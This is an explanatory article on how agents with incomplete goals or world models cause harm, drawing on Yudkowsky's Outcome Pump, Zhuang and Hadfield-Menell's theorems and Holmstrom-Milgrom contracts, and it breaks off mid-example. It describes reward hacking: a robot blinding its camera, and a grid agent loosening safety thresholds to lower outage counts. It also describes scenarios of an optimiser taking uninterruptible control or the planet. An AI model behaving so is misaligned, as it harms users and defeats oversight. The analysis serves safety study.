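# How incomplete descriptions of consequences lead agents to harmful choices

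## What it is to act on a true but incomplete description

An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. People are agents, and so are some computer programs. Many agents act for a principal, a person or organisation that has to describe the result it wants. No description covers everything. Someone who asks a cleaner to finish an office by six o'clock does not mention the papers on the desks or the fish tank, and usually has no need to, because the cleaner knows what to leave alone. Harm can follow when an agent makes the description true in a way the principal would never have accepted. People have always had this problem with one another, but it is a particular concern in AI safety research because a program may search through far more ways of satisfying a description than its principal has thought of.

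### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with a story about an imaginary machine that has no intelligence. An old woman is trapped in a burning building, and her child, who uses a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The child owns an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The device does not accept English, so the child holds up a photograph to let its scanners pick out the mother's body, then enters a rule that the further she gets from the centre of the building, the lower the chance of a reset. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air and out of the building. This outcome satisfies the rule, which covered her distance from the centre but not her safety.

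Let p(o) be the probability that an outcome o would have had without the device, and r(o) the probability that the device resets time if o happens. Time reruns until an outcome occurs without a reset, so the probability that o is the final outcome is proportional to p(o) × (1 − r(o)). In Yudkowsky's example, the device resets time in 99% of cases after a coin lands heads and in 1% after it lands tails, which changes the odds in favour of tails from 1 to 1 to 99 to 1. The calculation uses only p and r, and doesn't include whether the mother is alive.

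The user can try to repair the rule by forbidding outcomes that scatter the building materials over a large volume. In Yudkowsky's continuation, the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each repair excludes one bad outcome but leaves others possible, and the list of things the user turns out to care about keeps growing: her life, her health, whether the rescue traumatises her, whether she ends up alone on a desert island, whether the family dog dies in the process. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

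### Would the device have sent firemen?

Some readers of the essay have objected that the story is wrong about how its own machine would behave. Firemen rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw people out of them, and a device that reweights probabilities should normally produce the common outcome. Suppose the chance of an ordinary rescue is 1 in 100 and the chance of an explosion that throws the mother clear is 1 in a million, so that rescue is 10,000 times as likely. If the rule accepts every outcome in which she is a hundred metres away within twenty minutes, that ratio does not change. Even if the rule resets 99% of the rescues and none of the explosions, rescue is still 100 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely than rescue only if the rule favours it more than ten-thousandfold or excludes rescue altogether, as it would if the user required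 her to be a hundred metres away within five seconds.

Yudkowsky says that the reset probability falls with distance, but he doesn't specify how steeply. In another of his examples, a machine pays out money, and a $100 payment is ten times as likely to escape a reset as a $10 payment. If the probability falls that gradually with distance, the objection looks correct. But he presents such rules as a way to get the highest possible outcome, which requires a fall steep enough to outweigh ordinary probabilities. He adds that a nuclear weapon would achieve even greater distance.

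Defenders of the story also replied that the relevant probabilities belong to physics and need not match anyone's sense of what usually happens. Over a few minutes, a small local rise in temperature near a gas supply might be a smaller departure from the expected course of events than a fire crew setting out early. Others answered that the smallest departure might be a fault in the device's own sensors or a change in a fireman's decision. Nobody can settle this for a fictional machine, but both sides agree that the result depends on how hard the device optimises, meaning how far it moves from what would have happened anyway in order to get a higher score.

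A quantilizer is a design for an agent that picks at random among the better options in some trusted range of actions instead of always taking the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but a picker who optimises as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad apples. If a share e of the trusted actions is harmful, and the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, the chance of harm is at most e/q. With one harmful action in a million and a pick from the top 1%, that is at most 1 in 10,000. With a pick from the top millionth, the limit is 1, which is no protection. The design also needs an explanation of where the trusted range of actions comes from, a question that *Embedded Agency* raises too.

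Staying close to ordinary behaviour does not always help. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a common safeguard in the training of language models. Developers train the model to score well on a measure learned from human judgements, which always contains some error, and add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour. The paper proves that if very large errors are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution), relaxing the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes. If they are less rare (a heavy-tailed distribution), some models can reach any score while being no more useful than the original. The measures the paper tested looked light-tailed, though it warns that later ones may not be. So the objection to Yudkowsky's story holds only if very large errors are rare enough, and the story does not say how rare they are.

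*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects a general limit on how strongly an agent optimises, because it would restrict the agent's planning everywhere and so reduce performance too much. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is more favourable to limits. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will bring about a catastrophe, and that the right limit on its capability both prevents this and yields valuable results. In the paper's informal example, a humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an equally arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. This is consistent with one part of the readers' objection, that a bad description makes a weak optimiser mostly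 useless and a strong one dangerous. However, the proofs are about a mathematical model, and they don't establish how closely real systems meet its conditions.

### What the essay claims

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, which some people had cited as proof that he and MIRI once expected superintelligent machines to have difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He denies that he held that view or that the essay argues for it. He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of their shortest complete description. The essay describes this length as finite but not small. This complexity matters for what goals someone would have to give a machine, since a machine might fully understand human values and still pursue other goals.

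Critics of the note replied that language models already carry out most instructions as people intend, which is more than understanding them, so expressing wishes in a usable form looks easier than the story suggests. Yudkowsky answered that what must go into the goal is just as long whether or not a machine can work it out. Both points seem right, and they are compatible. A model that has absorbed a great deal of ordinary human text can fill in much of what a request leaves out. The Outcome Pump cannot fill in anything, so it represents language models poorly but shows clearly what happens when the description alone determines the outcome.

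### The terms

A state is the condition of the world at a moment, and an action is something an agent does that may change the state. An outcome is the result, which may be a final state or a whole history. An attribute is an aspect of an outcome that someone may care about, such as the time taken or the files kept.

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step, and the agent tries to make that number large. Optimisation is the search for actions that do so. Marklund and colleagues denote the principal's real preferences by a reward function r*, which is too complicated to write out, and the agent works with a substitute, r̂. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of r̂, but r* determines how good the result is for the principal. The substitute is a proxy objective, which is the goal given to the agent and covers only some of the attributes the principal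 cares about. An unmentioned attribute is anything the principal cares about that the proxy objective leaves out.

A description picks out a set of outcomes. It is true if the actual outcome belongs to the set, and incomplete if outcomes within the set differ in an attribute that matters to someone. Almost every description is incomplete by this standard, and most cause no harm.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the direct route takes ten seconds and breaks the vase, the detour takes twelve, and the robot loses one point per second. The direct route scores −10 and the detour −12, so the robot breaks the vase to save two seconds. If the owner would have waited a minute to keep the vase, the true scores are −70 for the direct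 route and −12 for the detour. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of its assigned goal. Amodei and colleagues argue that a goal about one part of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, and that an indifferent agent will accept major disruption for a tiny gain. The size of the loss does not depend on the size of the gain, and a theorem on incomplete goals gives conditions under which the loss has no limit.

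### False beliefs and faulty measures

Omission is easy to confuse with error. The robot in the example may know that the vase will break, so it need not have any false belief to correct. If it had mistaken the vase for a plastic one that would bounce, the remedy would have been to correct that belief. The Outcome Pump is a clearer case of omission because it has no beliefs that could be false. As a rough test, the problem is an error if preventing the harm requires somebody to withdraw a statement, and an omission if it only requires adding one. The test does not always give a clear answer, because an agent that assumes everything missing from its description will stay the same has turned an omission into a false belief. Amodei and colleagues note a likeness to the frame problem, an old difficulty in representing knowledge efficiently for machines.

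The boundary with reward hacking is less settled, because researchers use the term in wider and narrower senses. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match its designer's actual preferences, and uses "reward hacking" for any exploitation of that mismatch to gain high reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise collects examples of agents that satisfy the task as defined but not as intended. On these definitions, breaking the vase could count as reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues distinguish the vase case from reward hacking. Their examples of reward hacking include a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no mess, and that disables its vision or covers the mess with something it cannot see through.

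The narrower usage is more helpful here because it separates two kinds of failure. When the robot moves the box, the statement "the box is across the room" is true, and the harm is in something the statement doesn't mention. When the cleaning robot blinds itself, the office is still not clean, and only the robot's measurement suggests that it is. Yudkowsky's story contains both failures. The explosion really does move the mother away from the building. But the Outcome Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and every rule automatically carries a huge penalty for outcomes in which the user presses it. The penalty was supposed to track regret, but it tracked only button presses, so it didn't apply when a burning beam killed the user before they could reach the button.

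### Where the omission sits

Different omissions call for different repairs, and it helps to ask at which point one more piece of information would have prevented the harm.

An agent's goal may leave out a consequence that the agent knows about. Suppose a courier firm pays its drivers for each parcel they deliver before noon, and a driver leaves a box of books on an open doorstep in the rain. He has delivered the parcel, and he knows that rain damages books, but his pay does not depend on their condition. Telling him more about the weather would not change his choice, so the firm would have to change what it pays for. Amodei and colleagues think that designers who write "perform task X" should often have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

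A person can also have the right goal and lack a fact about the world. Someone cleaning a bathroom knows that bleach whitens tiles and that an acid descaler removes limescale, and uses both at once. She wants to keep her lungs unharmed, and her description of the situation is true, but it omits the chlorine gas that the two products give off together. The omission is in her world model, an agent's internal account of what its actions lead to, so a better goal would not have helped her.

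Requests can also be incomplete. A woman asks her nephew to clear out the garage by Saturday, and he takes everything to the tip, including a broken bicycle she meant to repair. He wanted to please her and understood what taking things to the tip involves, so neither his goal nor his knowledge of consequences was the main problem. She had given him an underspecified instruction, one that leaves its goal, context or limits unstated or open to several readings. "Clear out" can mean tidy or empty. Another sentence from her or a question from him would have saved the bicycle. Coding agents can fail in the same way when they delete files nobody told them to keep. The 2016 scheme of Amodei and colleagues has no separate heading for this case, perhaps because they mainly had in mind agents that receive a reward function rather than a written instruction.

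Finally, a description may be incomplete because the person judging the result cannot see everything that matters. A landlord approves a repair from accurate photographs of a dry, freshly painted wall, but the pipe behind it still leaks. The landlord cares about the pipe, and may even have mentioned it, but cannot open up the wall after every job. Amodei and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray telephones. Asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything would be a check on its work, but nobody can ask them very often. When developers train a reward function on people's judgements, the resulting proxy objective is likely to omit attributes that the evaluators could not see, and the agent then pursues that objective in places where no evaluator is looking.

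## Goals that leave out something that matters

The courier who leaves books in the rain gains nothing from ruining them, so the damage is limited to one wet box. A stronger claim is that agents with incomplete goals tend to push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described a system that optimises a function of n variables although its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people who care about one of those variables may find the result highly undesirable.

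An agent has a reason to push an omitted variable to an extreme value only if that variable affects the objective. Otherwise, every value suits the agent equally well. Russell's claim therefore depends on a connection between what the goal includes and what it omits, usually that both use the same limited resource. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. The instruction leaves out obeying speed limits, braking gently and keeping pedestrians safe, all of which take time. The car can save a few seconds by compromising slightly on any of these, and a few more by ignoring it altogether.

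Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward partly for keeping the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

### A model of the exchange

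*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this kind of exchange mathematically. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal cares about. The principal's utility U rises with every attribute. A feasibility constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same capacity. Each attribute has a minimum value.

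The agent receives a proxy objective that rises with J of the L attributes, where J < L, and doesn't depend on the others. It changes the world gradually, never leaving the feasible states, and in the long run it brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent works.

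They prove in Theorem 1 that if an agent eventually settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed capacity to raise an attribute the proxy does mention, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

The theorem does not establish that the final state is bad. A landlord who cares only about profit will heat the flats to the legal minimum, but if that minimum is 21 degrees, the tenants may be happy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result may not be suboptimal.

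### The recommender, worked by hand

One example is a recommender system, software that chooses which videos, articles or posts a user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the user's finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle on a proxy that contains only A and B.

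Suppose the floors are zero and the system starts at A = B = 1 and C = D = 7. These starting values are invented, but they fit a chronological feed with plenty of diversity and little revenue. The squares sum to 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, so there is no spare capacity, and any gain in A and B has to come out of C and D. Suppose also that A and B rise together while C and D fall together.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
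|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early transfers do increase utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra capacity it uses. In this example it equals 1/(2s), where s is the current amount. At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so a little capacity adds seven times as much utility when spent on revenue. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and each further transfer loses more utility than it gains. In the last row, the proxy gains 0.14 while C and D together lose 2.

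The proxy rises all the way down the table, so designers who looked only at A and B would see continued improvement and no sign of a problem.

The final utility also depends on how many attributes the proxy includes. With floors at zero, an agent that maximises the sum of J of the four attributes ends with a utility of 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. A company that left out only well-being would finish at 17.3, above its starting point of 16, even though well-being had fallen to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every pair of attributes as a possible proxy, and each pair eventually produced a loss from their starting point. Every pair also produces a loss in this version, from 16 to 14.1.

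How serious such a loss is depends on what it is compared with. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theorists usually compare an agent with the best possible one, which puts disappointing and harmful results on the same scale. They propose two other reference points, V₀ and V₁. V₀ is the value if nobody deploys an agent, and V₁ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. For a player building a city in the computer game Minecraft, V₁ might be the value of a world of randomly placed blocks. A result with value V is catastrophic to degree η if V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V₁).

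If the feed would otherwise stay as it was, V₀ is 16, and the results between 16 and 20 in the table are improvements, though most fall short of the best. If a feed unrelated to anyone's wishes would be worth 6, the final result of 14.1 has lost 1.9 of the 10 points between the two references. It is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.19, which is harmful but far from a disaster.

### When the loss has no limit

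The recommender's loss stops at 14.1 because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which lowering that minimum far enough can make the result arbitrarily bad.

The theorem considers, for any level of utility u, the states that are both feasible and worth at least u. This set must be compact for every u, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than u. At least one unmentioned attribute must also have a low enough minimum value. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility down to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whichever optimisation method is used. Utility then stays down if the proxy rises steadily towards its limit, but it may recover for a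 while before dropping again if the proxy rises unevenly.

The acceptable states are those that are feasible and worth at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, if the unmentioned attribute's minimum is low enough, the agent can raise its score by giving up a little more of that attribute to gain a little more of a mentioned one. The best scores therefore lie outside the acceptable set, and an agent that gets close enough to the maximum has to leave the set.

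An invented case with two attributes, x and y, shows how large the effect can be. The goal includes x but omits y. The two can add up to at most 10, and utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each unit lost from either attribute doubles the harm from that attribute. At x = y = 5, utility is about −0.06. An agent that maximises x will push y to its lowest possible value. If that value is 0, utility falls to about −1. If it is −5, utility falls to about −32, and if it is −10, to about −1,024.

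If the utility function is instead x + y, the agent still pushes y to its floor, but each unit of y it gives up yields a unit of x that the principal values just as much, so the principal never loses anything. Compactness fails here because the acceptable states form an infinitely long strip. The theorem also holds in reverse, so whenever compactness fails, some incomplete proxy allows the agent to reach the best possible score while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

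So competition for resources is not enough, because the exchange also has to get worse as it goes on. It probably does in most ordinary cases, since people value the tenth hour of free time less than the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and two other conditions are met. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows and must tend to zero, and every extra unit must use at least some fixed minimum of capacity.

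The condition about floors is harder to apply to real cases because most real attributes have a floor. A feed cannot have less than zero diversity, for example, so unlimited loss is an idealisation. The practical question is whether things become unacceptable before the attribute reaches its floor, as they clearly would if the attribute were the number of people alive. The theorem also covers only the long run and gives no estimate of how soon the losses begin.

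### Goals that mention everything

The model covers only proxies that drop an attribute completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that a proxy may depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Cross and colleagues found a condition under which such proxies can also be catastrophic.

They also studied a finite world in which developers test an agent's values before deploying it. The test guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values for at most a share β of all possible outcomes. Suppose people value some outcomes more than others and regard none as perfect. If β allows the agent to misjudge even one outcome, some set of values will pass the test and lead to the worst possible outcome when optimised strongly enough.

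One example is a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 to sending only the first round a bend, 0.4 to sending only the second, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but assigns 1 to the crash, so it chooses the crash. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and a test strict enough to exclude every catastrophic set of values could not allow a mistake about even one setting.

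Strictly speaking, the junction agent's goal contains an error rather than an omission, since repairing it means correcting a number. The theorem also shows only that such values exist, not how likely training is to produce them. But it weakens one natural response to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, which is to keep adding attributes until the list is complete.

### When an omission does no harm

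Most omissions cause no trouble, and the model helps to explain why. If an omitted attribute takes no capacity away from the attributes in the goal, the agent gains nothing by lowering it. For example, a recommender's goal doesn't protect the colour of the office carpet, but the recommender gains nothing by changing it and will usually leave it alone.

Other unmentioned attributes improve along with the goal as long as conditions are ordinary. A person whose heart is beating is usually alive and reasonably well, so a goal about heartbeats seems to cover health. But a machine can keep an unconscious patient's heart beating for years, and an agent that searches widely enough may find that this is the most reliable way to achieve the goal.

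Even a badly flawed goal can be useful if the agent optimises it weakly, as the railway junction shows. Cross and colleagues describe a Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for that outcome and k is its optimising power, and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the initial probability is 1% for the crash and 33% for each of the other settings. The expected human value is 0.66 when k is 0. It rises to 0.79 when k is 5 and 0.81 when k is 10, because the agent is mostly shifting probability towards letting both trains go straight on. Although the goal stays the same, the expected human value falls to 0.73 when k is 20 and 0.16 when k is 50.

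Stopping early has a similar effect. The recommender's owners would do best to stop it when the proxy reaches 10, and they still benefit if they stop it before 14. To know when to stop, they need some information about C and D, the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy is worth using at the right level of optimisation, however little information a designer can pass on about the true preferences, but their proof does not identify that level.

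Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies that don't involve weakening the agent. One is to hold fixed the attributes that the goal doesn't mention, and the other is to let the principal revise the goal as the agent works.

### Are extremes inevitable?

Some alignment researchers have objected that Russell's claim assumes a goal with no upper limit. For example, a widget-making AI might have five policies to choose from. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and rebuilding the universe for widget production yields 10⁶⁰. An AI whose goal is to make as many widgets as possible will choose the last policy, but one whose goal is to make exactly 15 can use efficient methods and leave everything else roughly as it was.

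Because the world is uncertain, an AI with a modest target can still drive the variance in its results to an extreme low. Suppose the AI's utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected utility is then −Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)², where E(v) is the average number and Var(v) is the variance, a measure of how widely the number scatters around that average. If two factories both average 15, an ordinary one with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4, while one with spare machinery, control over its suppliers and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores −0.01. The AI prefers the second, and it would then prefer a factory that nobody could interrupt.

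A wider target helps only partly. If any number from 10 to 20 counts as complete success and the output follows a normal distribution, the ordinary factory already succeeds about 98.8% of the time. The AI can gain at most 1.2 percentage points by taking more control, but a strong optimiser will still take more control if the goal includes nothing that doing so would make worse.

The blog post *AGI is likely to be cautious* makes a different objection, that an agent is likely to push variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible but is unsure about physics or rivals elsewhere in the universe should hesitate to commit all its resources to one plan. The post predicts that many intelligent agents will learn before acting, avoid steps they cannot reverse and use only resources they are sure they can spare.

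The same author concedes that this probably does not improve humanity's chances of survival. An agent could store human DNA and then treat the elimination of people as reversible. Commenters added that learning can itself require extreme measures, since a telescope much better than any humans have built might use up a good part of the Earth's resources. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could take control of the planet without killing anyone and settle the remaining questions afterwards.

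One critic said that Russell's claim follows straightforwardly from optimisation theory and that the post had not addressed this. The author replied that textbook optimisation allows a free choice among all values, while in the real world reaching some states makes others unreachable. For example, nobody could restore the Earth after it had fallen into a black hole. This is a fair point about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which assumes that the agent eventually gets as close as possible to the best score, so their theorem would not cover an agent that never risked doing so.

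But this kind of caution protects only what the agent might still need for its own goal. The agent would preserve a forest that could contain useful chemicals, but only until it had finished studying the forest. The author expects the agent to make the paperclips eventually. Caution seems more likely to delay the harm than to prevent it, though a delay could be valuable if people used it to correct the goal.

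### Paying for what can be measured

Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect what the tests did not measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. The opponents thought a fixed wage would be better. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may neglect quality and the care of their machines if the factory cannot easily check either.

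The limited resource in this model is the worker's attention. For two tasks of which the employer can measure only the first, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay per unit of measured performance:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how much effort on each task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement. The formula applies when the worker puts some effort into both tasks.

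If the measurement is perfect, the denominator equals 1. Let B₁ be 10 and B₂ be 8. If the tasks do not affect each other, the best rate is 10, the full value of the measured work. If they compete, with C₁₂/C₂₂ equal to 0.5, the best rate falls to 6. If they support each other, with a ratio of −0.5, it rises to 14. If the ratio is 0.5 again but the unmeasured task is worth 24, the best rate is −2, so the employer should pay less for more measured output. The right strength of an incentive therefore depends on what it draws attention away from, even when the measurement contains no error.

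Holmstrom and Milgrom use a special case to explain why contracts for home improvements so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice, and without these the job is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without extra reward and does not mind how they are divided. Suppose he will work eight hours and the job is worth the square root of (hours of care × hours spent on punctuality). On a fixed wage, he divides his time as the homeowner asks, four hours to each, and the job is worth 4. With even the smallest bonus for punctuality, he spends all his time on that and the job is worth 0. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

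The collapse is this abrupt because of the assumption that the contractor finds all tasks equally easy to exchange. The general tendency has some support in how firms behave. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry in which the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff was how hard individual sales were to measure. Their theory predicts that such staff earn lower commissions than independent agents. They also compare fast-food franchisees with managers of company-owned branches. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their business, kept at least 90% of sales, while the managers typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. These patterns fit the theory, though other differences between firms could also contribute to them.

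The model includes other remedies besides weak incentives. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For example, a school could have some teachers drill basic skills and others teach writing and discussion.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for the fixed wage explicitly assumes that people do some useful work without extra pay. Teachers, for example, encourage curiosity even though no bonus depends on it. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does no such work, because it optimises only its proxy. Weakening its optimisation reduces the harm to attributes the proxy leaves out, but gives the agent no reason to look after them. A language model that has learned from human writing may be more like the teachers, in which case gentle training on a narrow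 goal could leave many of its useful habits in place.

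## World models that leave out a consequence

An agent can have a goal its principal fully endorses and still do harm, because its predictions leave out something its actions would cause. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The rule was unobjectionable, but the cars' model left out that edging forward would scare the birds off the road. Their developers later added this knowledge. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, use the case to show that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal can still cause unwanted side effects.

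Saisubramanian and colleagues' other driving examples are harder to classify. A car may yield to pedestrians and obey every traffic rule, and still drive fast through a puddle and drench someone on the pavement. They blame the limited scope of the car's model, which does not account for the undesirability of splashing people. But undesirability is a fact about what people want. If the car's reward depends only on travel time, the omission is in the goal, because the car would not slow down even if it predicted perfectly where the water would land. If the reward already covers the comfort of pedestrians, only the prediction is missing. The same doubt applies to cars that swerved left and right several times to work out their position in the lane, which could frighten a driver on a hilly road.

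In one of their cases, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. This was an error rather than an omission.

The knowledge is missing partly because designers cannot foresee every effect, and partly because an agent often works in conditions unlike those it was tested in. The problem with hair became known only after the vacuum cleaner reached Asia. People also differ in what they mind, so no single list of bad effects would suit every user.

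### Kinds of side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Range | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A splashed pedestrian; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Puddles on one road; puddles on every road to the destination |
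| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot dirtying rugs in a house full of them; the same robot in a house with one |
| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A box that dirties every rug it crosses; a box that sometimes slips and scratches the wall |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A scratch in view of the robot's camera; a scratch behind it |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Seagulls that stop the car; a splash that does not |

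One conjecture is that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to justify withdrawing the product. Side effects that don't interfere with the task are harder to find in advance. If a robot scratches a wall while moving a box, a test of whether it moved the box will not reveal the scratch. Sensors only partly help, because a robot may detect the scratch but have no information that anyone dislikes scratches.

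### When a coarse description is safe

Every model leaves out most of the world, so an agent needs some way to tell which details it can do without. Researchers in automated planning study this under the name of state abstraction. An abstraction is a rule φ that gives each state s a label φ(s), and the agent then plans with the labels alone. Let Q(s, a) be the value to the principal if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The labels are safe to act on if, for any two states s and t,

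φ(s) = φ(t) implies Q(s, a) = Q(t, a) for every available action a.

For a world model to leave out details safely, each action must be equally good in all situations that share a label. An agent that knows only the label then assigns each action the same value as an agent that knows the exact state, so it chooses equally well. A model of file deletion can therefore leave out the colour of a folder's icon, but it must include whether anyone still needs the files.

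This condition is stricter than necessary for a single choice. If one folder holds ten megabytes of junk and another holds ten gigabytes, deleting the second is worth more, but deleting is the right choice for both. The difference matters when the agent has time to clear only one.

Exact equality is also rare. Suppose that, for each action, the values under one label differ by at most ε, and the agent uses their average. It can overrate the action it picks by up to ε and underrate the best action by up to ε, so it loses at most 2ε on one choice. This bound is reassuring if ε is small, such as the value of a few seconds, but it doesn't rule out a serious loss if ε is as large as the value of a company's records.

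An incomplete description that has served an agent well can become dangerous when the agent gains a new ability, such as permission to delete files. On Windows, a directory junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. A program that only reads files can treat a junction and a full copy as the same thing, because it finds the same contents in both. A program that deletes everything it finds inside a folder needs to distinguish them, because deleting through the junction removes the original files.

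### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding work of Bayesian decision theory. In that theory, a person assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each outcome, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Savage confined the theory to "small worlds", which ignore distinctions that a more detailed description would make. Each state of a small world therefore covers many detailed states.

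Savage summed up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with crossing a bridge when you come to it, in a sentence his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which people can always look before they leap, and a large world as one in which they can cross some bridges only when they come to them.

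Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside small worlds, and Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, offers an explanation. Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with each other, not that her probabilities be accurate. Before applying the axioms, she has to imagine everything she might later learn, ask what she would then believe, and revise her gut feelings until they all fit together. She can finish this exercise only if the world is small enough. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle about gambles in this way after an encounter with the economist Maurice Allais, because they were inconsistent.

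Binmore compares careless use of the theory to careless use of Euclid's geometry, which is very nearly accurate for a triangle drawn in a field but fails for one large enough to follow the curve of the Earth. Greek geometers who measured only locally would not have noticed the error. In a large world, he argues, a person with limited time should examine likely events more closely than unlikely ones, then think again if something happens that she had not examined properly. This is sensible advice about beliefs, but it works for actions only if she can still undo what she has already done.

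### Looking before deleting

Suppose a coding agent tidying a project finds an old test folder. Using invented numbers, say that deleting the folder earns 1 point. There is a 2% chance that the folder contains a link that would make the deletion remove live files too, and losing those files subtracts 1,000 points. The agent can inspect the folder first, which subtracts 0.1 points, and will leave the folder alone if it finds a link.

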